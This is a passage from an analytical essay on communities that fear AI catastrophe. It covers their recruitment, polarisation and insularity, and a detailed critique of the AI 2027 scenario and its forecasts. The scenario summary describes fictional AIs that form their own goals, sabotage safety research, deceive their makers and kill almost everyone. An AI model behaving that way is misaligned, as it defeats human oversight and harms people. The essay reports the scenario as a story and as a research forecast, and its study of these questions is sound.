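A more basic problem is that the belief and the attitude overlap. Someone who thinks humans will soon destroy the world will naturally rate nuclear war as a severe risk, and might expect the end because they were already worried about nuclear war. The study can't show which came first. The overlap would be even greater for AI, since believing that AI will probably kill everyone is itself a judgement about how severe the risk is.

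The 15% and 16% figures also pool all five categories, so they don't show how well the beliefs predict attitudes to technology. If the random assignment produced groups of equal size, only about 280 people answered about technological risk. That category included disinformation as well as AI, and a person could be alarmed by disinformation without having any view about superintelligence.

### The people who welcome the end

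As the last row of the table shows, people who thought the end of the world would be good were *more* willing to support extreme measures against global risks, though one might expect them to do nothing. The researchers found that neither religious fundamentalism nor conspiratorial thinking accounted for this, and they call the result puzzling.

Part of the answer may be that people who expect a good end seldom expect it to destroy everything. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity*, a study of religion and climate attitudes, describes earlier research on mostly young evangelical students for whom the apocalypse meant renewal, not just destruction. People who hope for a restored Earth have no particular reason to want a debt crisis or a pandemic first.

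The choice of measures might also help explain the result. Overthrowing the social order is a drastic way to fight a pandemic, but it could appeal to someone who thinks the present order will be replaced anyway. Neiheisel and Djupe's finding that apocalyptic belief goes with a range of anti-democratic attitudes fits this reading. It would help to know whether people who welcome the end favour the spending as much as the overthrow, because the result is much less puzzling if they mainly favour the overthrow.

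Billet told DW that people who think their actions matter and expect a utopia after the world ends can tolerate threats that distress others.

### Four people on the scale

None of this research sampled an AI catastrophe community. The participants were Americans and Canadians who were Christian, Jewish or Muslim or had no religion, and the team tested the links between beliefs about the end of the world and attitudes to risk only in the United States. The table applies the findings to four invented people, and their positions in it are guesses about how such people would answer.

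| | Close? | Human cause | Divine cause | Personal control | Good or bad? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researcher | Fairly | High | Low | Medium | Very bad |
| Believer in biblical prophecy | Very | Medium | High | Low | Good |
| Fatalist | Very | High | Low | Very low | Bad |
| Enthusiast for machine successors | Very | High | Low | High | Good |

The findings predict that the AI safety researcher will see technological risk as severe, because she thinks the end may be close and that humans would cause it. They also predict that she will tolerate little of that risk, because she expects nothing good to come of the end. Her beliefs that the end may be close, that humans would cause it and that she has some control over it predict support for extreme measures, but her bleak view of the outcome predicts less support. The three measures in the survey are also a poor match for what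 people in her field ask for. For example, she might want an international treaty that halts the largest training runs but be appalled by martial law.

Her score for closeness is also less certain than it looks. The scale measures how strongly people agree with statements about the end, and a person can treat a catastrophe as an emergency without expecting it. If she puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10%, as Hubinger roughly does, she thinks the world will probably still be here, and she might disagree that it will end in her lifetime. A believer in prophecy who agreed would then score higher than she does, even if he had never worried about it.

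The fatalist shares most of her opinions about AI but thinks nothing he does will make a difference. The findings predict that he would be just as alarmed but less willing to back drastic action. This is the most plausible of the four predictions, and it matters to campaigners because a warning that convinces researchers both that the danger is real and that they are helpless could turn them into fatalists. But the findings are correlational, so they can't show that giving people a sense of control would make them act.

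The prediction for believers in prophecy depends on which of their beliefs is stronger. They think the end is close and will be good, and both beliefs were associated with more support for extreme measures. But they also think God controls the end, which was associated with less support. If they see AI as a sign foretold in scripture, they may be fascinated by news about it and see little point in regulating it.

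The findings are hardest to apply to people who expect AI to replace humanity and think that would be good because the machines would be worthy successors. The findings predict that these people have a high tolerance for technological risk, which seems right. But the findings also predict that they would support extreme measures to prevent the replacement, which seems wrong, since people with these hopes more often complain that AI is moving too slowly. They might support spending 10% of GDP on AI, but they would want the money spent on building it. In Billet's survey, the people who looked forward to the end were disproportionately evangelicals and Muslims, and nonreligious people rarely saw anything good in it. Because the link between welcoming the end and supporting extreme measures rests largely on religious hope, it may not hold for people whose hopes are about machines.

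## How people join and why they stay

No one seems to have surveyed a random sample of people in AI catastrophe communities about why they joined. The evidence comes from people who agreed to talk to a journalist, people academics found by following the field's funding, and people who answered a survey they saw on a forum. These methods all favour people who are active and like talking about the subject, and mostly miss those who read for a few months and lost interest. People also tend to make their reasons neater when they look back.

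### An outsider's path

John Sherman, from Baltimore, had won a Peabody Award as a television journalist and was running his own company when he came across Yudkowsky's TIME article in March 2023. That November, a friend quoted him in Brockel Press' *Literally everyone on Earth will die* (2023), where he called himself "an optimist to my core" and said the article had changed his outlook "more than anything I thought was remotely possible." By then he had started *For Humanity*, a podcast solely about the threat of extinction.

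The Center for AI Safety later hired John Sherman to bring the subject to the public. In its announcement, *John Sherman Joins CAIS as Director of Public Engagement*, he complained that the conversation had been "hidden from the public" for too long. Transformer reports that the centre parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. He said he regretted the language and had meant that the public would reasonably want AI shut down once it understood the risk. He has carried on and now runs both a non-profit and the AI Risk Network.

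Sherman says the argument convinced him before he knew anyone in the field, so friends and salary can't explain why he took it seriously. But many other people must have read the same article and gone on with their lives. Sherman had spent decades making television and video, and he thought hardly anyone was explaining the warning to ordinary people. The article may explain why he believed the warning, and his skills may explain how he acted on it. He continued after losing the job, which suggests that pay isn't what keeps him involved. Still, this account comes from a friend and from interviews he gave as a campaigner, and campaigners can benefit from telling a story of sudden conversion.

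### What draws people in

Evan Osgood, a student at the University of Pennsylvania, also credits an argument. He is one of several young effective altruists and former camp members interviewed in 34th Street Magazine's *Saving Everyone, Everywhere, Across Space and Time* (2026). Before his last year of high school, he spent 12 days in Berkeley at the Atlas Fellowship. Researchers came to speak about alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act in accordance with human values, and convinced him that the problem was serious. Atlas had chosen 100 teenagers from more than 4,000 applicants and offered scholarships of up to $50,000. Because he heard the argument at a program that had just selected him as exceptional, it is hard to know whether it would have been as convincing elsewhere.

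Some people accept the conclusion without following the argument. *Ideas for improving epistemics in AI safety outreach*, a post from inside the field, describes reading group members who skim the texts and leave as believers. Many experts outside the field may never have come across the argument. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Some of the other 79% may know the idea under another name, but many have presumably never encountered it.

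Moral duty is the main motive in the account of Hazem Hassan, who revived Penn's effective altruism club. He had planned to become an entrepreneur and donate his income. Then he read a forecast in which even sceptics put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 7.6%, or about one in 13. He told the magazine that a career in AI safety would obviously be worth it if it could reduce those odds to one in 13.1.

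Going from 1/13 to 1/13.1 lowers the probability of catastrophe by about 0.06 percentage points. If the catastrophe would kill half of eight billion people, that reduction saves about 2.3 million lives on average, more than almost any donor could hope to save. The argument's weak point is its assumption that one career could shift the world's odds that much. Hassan also described the forecast as the chance that half of humanity dies, but according to the magazine it also covers a collapse in average happiness, which might kill far fewer people.

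Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, worked at a think tank on the welfare of wild animals before she became an activist, according to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). We would expect someone motivated by a sense of duty to move from one neglected moral problem to another, though inferring her motive from her career is a guess.

Other people mainly want company. Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at UCLA who studies the AI safety community, recalls in Overthink's *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed* that people she met in 2019 wore effective altruism merchandise but insisted they weren't effective altruists and just liked the community. Ahmed thinks one of the biggest things people look for is a place to discuss these ideas without stigma. Belonging would then matter even to someone who joined because of an argument, since people whose friends find their alarming beliefs ridiculous have a strong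 reason to make new friends.

Activism adds a sense of purpose. *Reflections on PauseCon 2026* is an attendee's account of a PauseAI gathering where people made signs, trained to lobby, met with politicians' offices and protested. The attendee found it motivating and came away more supportive of PauseAI, partly because its strategy was more reasonable than they had expected. Ahmed is more critical of the sense of purpose in the research world, describing a "self aggrandizing hero narrative" in which ordinary technical fixes become part of saving the future.

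Interest in the technical problem is harder to isolate. Ahmed and her colleagues noticed that recruits had often studied computer science, engineering, mathematics, statistics, physics or philosophy. That fits a love of puzzles, but people with those degrees are also the ones who can get the jobs. AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, surveyed about 125 alignment researchers and 250 other effective altruists around 2024. It recruited nearly all of them through posts on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. The researchers were most excited about testing models and working out what happens inside them. AE Studio suspects that these topics are popular because progress on them is quick, measurable and prestigious.

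*AI safety undervalues founders*, another post by an insider, argues that the field gives more prestige to rigour, moral scruple and "lone genius" research than to building organisations or coordinating people. Members may exaggerate these preferences. In AE Studio's survey, effective altruists overestimated how much their community valued high intelligence by a factor of about 2.5 and underestimated how much it valued hard work and people skills.

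Pay explains much more about why people work in AI laboratories than about why volunteers march with PauseAI. Ahmed mentions people making perhaps $400,000 a year working on alignment at Anthropic. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS, a training programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, have risen about twentyfold in three years, and that the programme is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. AI also became far more capable over those years, so the applicants may have wanted a good career, been frightened of AI, or both.

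The reasons people stay can differ from the reasons they came. Samuel Ratnam attended a high-school fellowship called Non-Trivial, which offers scholarships of $2,000 to $10,000, and came out "AI safety–pilled". He went back as a facilitator and tried to do the same for others. He now does alignment research and lives in an AI safety group house, even though he says the programme's worksheets feel as if they "indoctrinate you into an ideology". If Ratnam ever decided that the risk was small, he might need a new research topic and a new place to live. This gives him reasons to stay that have nothing to do with whether the original argument was sound. (Someone whose career depends on AI being safe has the opposite incentive.)

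### Four ways in

Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Winecoff and colleagues argue in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024) that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and AI safety researchers have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. The team began in 2022 by studying the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, who was later convicted of fraud. They then studied who did AI safety work and how those people produced knowledge about such a speculative subject. A talk notice from Princeton CITP, the university centre where the team worked, lists the four sites they analysed: forums and career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. It also mentions a companion study of how alignment researchers work.

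Starting from a large fund helps find the parts of the field that have money, but it tends to miss protesters. Ahmed herself says that the people who want to stop AI altogether are not particularly well funded. The portrait therefore fits researchers and students better than it fits PauseAI.

The paper opens with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and ends up building language models at a technology company. A student like her might pass through all four sites.

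A newcomer may start by reading a forum such as LessWrong. If she posts there, a moderator reviews her first contribution by hand, and other members vote on what she writes. *From paperclips to bombs*, a study of the forum's posts, explains that votes from members with more "karma" count for more. She learns to write in the way experienced members reward, and as her own karma grows, she starts to set the standard for later newcomers. The career site 80,000 Hours recommends problems it considers important, tractable and neglected, and lists jobs that work on them, so she can go from reading an essay about extinction to reading a job advertisement in an afternoon.

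To forecast the probability that AI causes a catastrophe by some year, a person first has to accept that the question makes sense and deserves an answer. Once she publishes her number, she has a position to defend and other forecasters to compare herself with. If she does well on questions that resolve soon, people may also start to trust her on questions that take longer to resolve.

The research site is easy to join. Ahmed describes people posting work on forums without peer review and quickly building on each other's results, because they think the matter is urgent. Our student can test a small idea over a weekend and get comments from people whose papers she has read. A programme like MATS might then give her a mentor, who might know of a job.

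A prize can attract people who would never join a forum. An outsider may enter for the money, but to have a good chance of winning she has to read the existing work and write something the judges recognise as an answer to their question. Even if she enters to disagree, she learns the community's vocabulary and may make some contacts.

Ahmed and colleagues think these practices reinforce each other. For example, a frightening forecast is a reason to fund research, and the research gives the forums something new to discuss. The programme notes for a later interview, *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, go further and describe a community "propped up by its own spiral of reproduced urgency".

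Medical schools also use their own vocabulary, prizes and career ladders to turn students into members of a profession, so this process is little evidence of whether a community's beliefs are true. It matters more whether outsiders can check the results. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) agrees with the study that there is a risk of an intellectual monoculture, but points out that the study proposes no minimum standards for research. The paper's own proposals include sharing research materials publicly and disclosing the results of attempts to break a system.

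Members have three grounds for objecting to this portrait. First, the community is less united than it looks. The effective altruists in AE Studio's sample rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk, and Ahmed accepts that not everyone she interviewed was an effective altruist or a longtermist (someone who gives great weight to people in the far future). Second, the field had little choice about building its own institutions. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed this work as "very fringe". Third, Field's survey suggests that people can share some of the concern without joining the community. Most of the experts surveyed had never heard of instrumental convergence, but 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

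### Growing more alarmed without new evidence

A group can become more alarmed even if nothing has happened to justify it, most simply through self-selection. People who already find AI frightening are more likely to join a group about AI catastrophe, so its average member will be more worried than the public from the start. This harms people's reasoning only if they treat the group's agreement as independent confirmation.

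To measure self-selection, researchers would have to ask newcomers for their estimates when they arrive and compare them with those of similar people who read the same essays but didn't join. Nobody seems to have done this. Readers of Astral Codex Ten, a blog popular with rationalists, might roughly resemble the second group. *ACX Survey Results 2025* reports that nearly 6,000 people took the blog's reader survey. An analysis titled *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 17% were extremely worried about existential risk from AI and 26% were somewhat worried, while 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. Reading a blog close to these ideas clearly doesn't convince everyone, and the people who join probably come mostly from the worried 43%.

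AE Studio also found that both of its groups scored higher than the general public on neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. Self-selection would produce this result, but thinking about extinction all day might too. Surveys of committed members have the same ambiguity. Ballan's *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* summarises the 2024 survey of about 1,850 effective altruists, which examined how people's priorities relate to their engagement with the movement. Such a relationship could mean that involvement changes people, or that people with certain priorities get more involved.

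After people join, discussion with others who lean the same way often moves them further in that direction, an effect called group polarisation. They hear more arguments for their side than against it, and some also adjust their views to fit what they think the group admires. Suppose five friends each put the chance of catastrophe at about 20%, each for a different reason. After an evening's discussion they all know five reasons, and might all say 35%. The increase can be sensible if the reasons are good and really are different. It is a mistake if all five got their reason from the same blog post, or if nobody knew the best objections.

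A proper test would record people's estimates privately before and after discussion, and assign some of them at random to groups with mixed opinions. There doesn't seem to be such a study of people who fear AI. The closest thing is an argument in the comments on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, which reports a survey of people attending an event. One side suspected that memos circulated for the event had swayed the answers. Someone replied that this had probably happened to some people, but that many had thought about the questions beforehand and had probably answered before engaging with the memos. Neither side could settle the question because they had no record of what the attendees had believed a month earlier.

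AE Studio found that alignment researchers generally did not expect human-level AI within five years but thought their colleagues did. This misperception could drive polarisation, because anyone who moved toward the imagined consensus would become more alarmed for no good reason. But these researchers had not moved, even though they thought they were in the minority.

*From paperclips to bombs* tracks how LessWrong's discussion changed by classifying 884 posts from the year before and the year after the release of ChatGPT. By its simplest measure, the share that dealt mainly with concrete dangers, such as criminals misusing existing systems, rose from 28.5% to 39.5%, while the share about abstract future threats fell. The study concludes that the forum did not split into camps, because most authors wrote about both. That conclusion depends on including posts that were hard to classify. Among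 the clearest cases, only 2.3% of authors appeared in both categories. Because the study measured topics, it does not show whether the forum became more or less frightened.

The last mechanism is that moderates leave. If a group has ten members, five of whom put the risk at 10% and five at 50%, the average is 30%. If three of the less worried members get bored and leave, the average rises to about 39%, although nobody has changed their mind. The two remaining moderates are now outnumbered and may find the discussion less pleasant, which would make them more likely to leave too. A study that followed up people who leave and asked for their estimates would show whether this happens, but again there seems to be none.

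The history of effective altruism offers a partial example. Brian Berkey, a professor at Penn's Wharton School, was moved by arguments about global poverty at 18 and still eats cheaply so that he can give the savings to poor people abroad. He told 34th Street Magazine that AI "wasn't on anyone's mind" in the early 2000s. He thinks extinction risks deserve more attention than they used to get, but he rejects the longtermist case for putting them first, and fears that the movement will shrink to "a narrow circle" of people who worry about AI. Berkey has stayed while the movement's focus has shifted away from his own, and he may have less influence on it as a result. AI work has also drawn people away from Penn's effective altruism club, which was empty when Hassan arrived because its organisers had graduated or taken leave "to do AI safety".

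Some of the community's habits work against all this. *From paperclips to bombs* lists humility, charitable reading of opponents and reasoning in probabilities among the things LessWrong's voting rewards, although the extra weight given to veterans' votes could equally protect their opinions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) is based on interviews with 17 experts, including the one in which Daniel Filan made his remark about oil companies. It asked them to answer from their own understanding rather than defer to others. According to Transformer, one of the experts' main complaints about their field was that it was "too insular". In mid-2026 *Community polls on alignment controversies II* began comparing the answers of a panel of 15 researchers with everyone else's, because its organisers had heard very different accounts of where the community stood.

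These communities criticize themselves in public more than most movements do, which makes it hard to believe that they are a simple case of groupthink. But most of the criticism comes from people who already accept that the subject is urgent. They can argue fiercely over which safety research is most promising without ever asking whether the danger is real.

Communities that expect climate change to bring down civilisation, such as Reddit's r/collapse, would make a useful comparison. They also attract people who are already worried and can lose their moderate members, but they offer far fewer well-paid research jobs. If their members stayed as long and grew as alarmed as people in AI safety, salaries and status would look less important as explanations for what happens in AI safety. Transformer instead compares AI safety with the wider climate movement, which grew from worried scientists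 into a global cause without a matching rise in the risk of attacks on oil executives.

### Who is missing

In AE Studio's sample, men outnumbered women by about nine to one among alignment researchers and two to one among other effective altruists. LessWrong's 2023 survey, as summarised in *From paperclips to bombs*, had 558 respondents, of whom 89% were recorded as male at birth, 79% were white and half lived in the United States. Both samples were made up of volunteers, but they would have to be very unrepresentative for the community to be balanced.

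Fear of AI alone doesn't explain who joins. A 2025 poll cited by Transformer found that women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men. Women who don't join may worry about different things, such as jobs and faked sexual images, that the field tends to treat as secondary. Or they may share the worry about extinction but dislike the people in these communities.

Class is harder to measure because the surveys record education instead. Two thirds of the LessWrong respondents had at least a bachelor's degree, and more than half worked in computing. The absent groups Transformer names include first-generation graduates who can't find work and content moderators in Nairobi who look at traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and co-founded a programme for people who make videos about AI safety, raised the objection about country, saying that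 "if brown people don't have a voice," no solution will benefit them.

The field is also small and close-knit. Transformer's article on insularity describes researchers in London and the San Francisco Bay Area who share offices, houses, partners and funders. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. It is also Transformer's main funder, so the article partly criticizes the publication's own backer. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, said it was "just so much easier" to take on somebody he already knew than to vet a stranger. The article also quotes researchers who studied claims that AI systems scheme against their makers. They found that most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors who already expected very powerful AI soon, and they warned of "groupthink". They thought scheming was a serious enough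 risk to deserve stricter evidence.

Defenders mostly cite speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, pointed out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, and said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. That is a good reason to publish before peer review, but a weaker one for not seeking outside criticism afterwards. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, one reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

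The dispute over widening the movement is about tactics as well as fairness. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, fears that a popular campaign would take on everyone's complaints about AI and eventually drop the issue of extinction. He also thinks it could damage the field's best asset, its credibility as a source of expertise. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First replies that Congress will act on AI anyway and will listen to whoever turns up. Humans in Control has taken McCoy's side in practice and is looking especially for students, parents and people in small towns and rural areas.

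### People who leave

Crystal Lin was co-president of the effective altruism club at the University of Toronto. The movement's central organisation gave the club grants and put Lin in touch with mentors, whom Lin found "proselytize–y". The club was only supposed to introduce students to some ideas, but it was hard to do that without implying that they should choose careers based on those ideas. Lin still found the ideas interesting but quit. "I didn't enjoy how instrumental I felt," Lin told 34th Street Magazine.

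The movement reasons that if AI safety needs talented people more than money, persuading two students to join does more good than joining alone. *Why field builders need more skin in the game* calls this the "classic EA pyramid scheme argument" and points out that if everybody followed it, nobody would be left to do the research. A student approached this way may also wonder whether a new friend likes her or is recruiting her.

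A woman the magazine calls Alice limited her contact with the community after attending Atlas. On the last night, while the others sang karaoke, an instructor took her into another room to debate whether biology explains why men do better in "logic or rational–based activities". He set a timer and told her she could leave when it went off. She was crying by the time it went off, but she stayed to argue. Two other men had challenged her in similar ways during the two weeks. She now leads advocacy work for minority students.

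Berkey condemned such behaviour and said that the movement had often failed to do so, but did not think the problem was unique to effective altruism. Hassan thought it might be, because people who pride themselves on considering any idea will also consider offensive ones. That openness protects a group from groupthink, but it can also drive out people who are tired of defending their equality, and the group then loses their criticism.

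Alice also suspects that extinction frightens rich white men because it is the only thing they have to fear. That could partly explain why the subject preoccupies some of them, but it wouldn't make the danger any less real. It also doesn't explain why people like Hassan, who grew up in Egypt, care about it.

Leaving an employer is different from leaving the community. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in protest because he thought the company took the danger too lightly. Lin and Alice left because of how people treated them. None of them is like the moderate in the earlier example, who looks at the arguments, decides that the chance of catastrophe is 1% and gradually stops taking part. Such people have no dramatic story to tell a journalist, and they don't answer surveys on forums they no longer read.

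## How the communities use scenarios, probabilities and stories

Members of communities focused on AI catastrophe spend a lot of time writing and debating stories about how a disaster might unfold. Readers estimate how likely a story is, look for its weakest step and publish their objections, and the writer then defends or revises it. These stories are risk narratives, meaning accounts of a danger with causes, actors, a sequence of events and an ending. The best-known example is *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues.

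### How AI 2027 works

In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote an imagined history of the years up to 2026. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, a reader who didn't notice the date could have taken it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of what then happened. Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after a public dispute. He wrote the sequel, *AI 2027*, with Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the top of RAND's all-time leaderboard; Thomas Larsen, who had done AI safety research; and Romeo Dean, a Harvard student. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, rewrote their drafts to make them more engaging.

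The team wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded it and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 readers. A panel beside the text shows changing numbers, and separate papers cover computing power, security, the AI's goals and the speed of progress.

The story is only partly based on those papers. In AXRP's *50* (2026), an interview for a podcast on AI safety research, Lifland said the team had put its forecasts of computing power straight into the story. The forecasts of when powerful AI would arrive mostly came later and set out reasoning the team had already used. Moving the whole plot by a year would have been too much work.

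The plot begins in mid-2025 with unreliable AI assistants. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, speeds up its own research by training systems that get better at programming. In early 2027 China steals the leading system, which puts the two countries in a close race. Each generation of AI helps build a more capable one, and OpenBrain has superintelligence by December. The systems also develop goals of their own. Staff see signs that an AI is sabotaging safety research, somebody resigns and leaks a memo to the New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

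In the "race" ending they carry on, and the AI builds a successor that shares its goals. Governments and companies hand over more and more of their work, and robots build factories that make more robots. The United States and China agree to merge their AIs into one meant to respect both sides' interests, but both AIs are already working for themselves. By 2030 the machines can manage without people, and the AI kills almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending the company takes a few months to switch to a safer way of building AI, and its system turns out to be trustworthy.

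The team thought the race ending more likely. Lifland told AXRP that they added the other partly because a single ending would have made them look more certain than they were. They also tried to write a hopeful ending in which making AI safe took a long time, but couldn't make the politics believable. The hopeful ending they published therefore needs some luck, since a few months of extra work happen to be enough. This is one of the better arguments for writing scenarios, because describing the meeting where governments agree to slow down is much harder than saying that they would. Still, the failure may reflect the limits of the writers' imagination more than how governments would act.

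Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Yoshua Bengio recommended the scenario but noted that "nobody has a crystal ball." Lifland told AXRP that a scenario feels "more pressing or real" to readers than an abstract argument, and that the response was larger than he expected. But he was disappointed that few good rival scenarios appeared, even though the team offered prizes for them. He was also disappointed that many readers focused too much on the year in the title.

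### The attack on the model

A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym published the most thorough criticism, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, in June 2025. It deals only with the forecast of when AI could do an AI researcher's coding far faster and more cheaply than a person. The forecast starts from measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimates the longest task an AI can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a person. The AI 2027 team put this at 15 minutes with 80% reliability for early 2025.

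They then gave about 40% of the probability to a curve in which the figure doubles in 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The second doubling takes 4.05 months and the third about 3.6. These periods add up to no more than 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months, so an unlimited number of doublings fits into less than four years, and the curve reaches infinity before the end of 2029 wherever it starts. The physicist pointed out that this would hold even if today's AI could manage only a nanosecond of work. That independence from the starting point is strange for a method meant to extrapolate from what AI can do now, even though the team could reply that they stop using the curve long before it reaches infinity.

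The physicist also drew six curves that each arguably fit METR's data, given a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. The curves implied that superhuman coding would arrive anywhere from mid-2026 to 2035, or never. The physicist endorsed none of them, and objected that the team had picked one narrow possibility and presented it as rigorous research, and that people were now "basing life decisions" on it.

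Lifland accepted some of the technical points and changed the model, and the project awarded the critic a $500 bounty. However, he told AXRP that he rejected the arguments against doing this sort of exercise at all. Other members also responded. *The practical value of flawed models* praised the critique but defended the use of imperfect models. *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts* objected that the critic demanded too close a match with past data and that the word "bad" in the critique's title was unnecessary. These are fair points about modelling, but they don't address the worry about life decisions. Someone deciding whether to leave university needs to know how far off the date could be, and a polished graph makes that harder to see.

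### How the dates moved

The year in the title of *AI 2027* caused much confusion. When the scenario came out, 2027 was the team's mode, the single year they thought most likely. Their medians, the years by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. Someone can think 2027 likelier than any other year and still put most of the probability on later years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, complained that several newspapers had compared the old mode with a new median and so exaggerated how much the forecasts had changed.

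They also collected their old statements. The table shows each man's median forecast for the year when there would be, roughly, an AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Forecast made in | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

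Part of the later movement came from AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model did, largely because the team expected less help from AI before that point. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with events and found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%.

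In April, Kokotajlo brought forward his median forecast for the automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). By August, the team thought that events were moving 70–90% as fast as in the story, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The largest change came on 10 November 2026. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that this put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the AI 2027 story. They all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They use the term to mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather keep than the world's best human researchers. They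 put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35–65%, and called for a pause.

The news made the scenario look better but the model look worse, because less than three months earlier even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given a speed-up this large by November a chance of under 4%. The new dates also depend heavily on one report, and METR said it would not be surprised if the true speed-up were anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate.

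### Why detail makes a story more believable and less probable

Every detail in a story is one more thing that has to turn out true, so adding details can only lower the probability of the whole. But details also supply causes, and people find an event easier to believe when they can see what would lead to it. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment in which professional forecasters judged events that might happen that year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two powers would break off relations. The second group gave the higher figure, even though its event included the first group's event. Tversky and Kahneman called this error the conjunction fallacy.

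An extinction story might have five steps: AI automates its own development, it becomes superintelligent, it has goals its makers did not want, the people in charge press on, and it kills everyone. If a reader gives each step a probability of 0.8, assuming the earlier steps have happened, the whole story has a probability of 0.8⁵, or about 0.33. A reader who finds every step likely should therefore still think the story will probably not come true.

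Lifland doubts the last step more than that. He told AXRP that he thought a misaligned AI was less than 50% likely to kill all humans, because keeping them alive would take so few of its resources. He said many of his co-authors had been close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Using 0.5 for the last step lowers the total to about 0.20. In the story, the AI also has a particular set of goals, which Lifland remembered the team considering perhaps 10% or 20% likely. Including that detail at 15% would lower the total to about 0.03.

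The probability of a single scenario is a poor estimate of the total danger, because AIs with many other goals could bring about the same ending. If three mutually exclusive routes to catastrophe each have a 5% chance, the total is 15%. A critic who wants to lower that total has to challenge a step that all the routes share, such as the claim that people could not shut the system down. A campaigner has to make sure that the routes are different, because telling the same story with three different weapons would count the same risk three times.

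Critics can go wrong in the other direction by splitting an event into many stages and multiplying their probabilities as though the stages were independent. Suppose nobody knows whether AI is hard to control, and the odds are even. If it is hard, all five steps are certain, and if it is easier, each has an independent 60% chance. Each step taken alone then has an 80% chance, and multiplying the five gives 33% again. The right answer is the average of 100% and 0.6⁵ (about 8%), which is 54%. Multiplying fails because each step that happens is evidence that AI is hard to control, which makes the next step more likely. Given the steps before them, the second to fifth steps have chances of about 85%, 89%, 93% and 95%.

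The estimate also depends on the number of stages. A cautious person who avoids giving any stage more than 90% will give the same event a probability of at most about 35% if it is split into ten stages and about 12% if it is split into twenty.

Lifland raised a related problem with writing scenarios. If something extraordinary has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome in any given month is that nothing extraordinary happens. But a writer who chooses the most likely outcome every month will describe three years without a shock, which has only about a one-in-three chance of happening. The team therefore tried to include some surprises. Lifland thought they had probably included too few, but he also knew that critics would find each one easy to mock.

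Ordinary futures don't make good stories either. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) compared the endings in the team's next scenario, *AI 2040*, from July 2026. In the hopeful ending, people count down to superintelligence at an "End Of The World Party". The future in which humanity does without superintelligence gets a few short paragraphs, and life in it goes on much as before. Wennerberg suspects that the writers find apocalypse a bit thrilling. The writers say they treated this future briefly because it is unrealistic, and both explanations could be true.

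### P(doom) as a habit

P(doom) compresses all of a person's stories about AI into one number. With a number, two people who both call themselves "very worried" may discover that one means 5% and the other 60%. Anyone can also see later whether they changed their minds, and a number is easier to dispute than a vague feeling of worry. But people often repeat the number without the question that was asked, as these public statements show.

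| Who and when | Chance | Outcome | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, November 2020 | About 50% | A "point of no return" | By 2030 | None stated |
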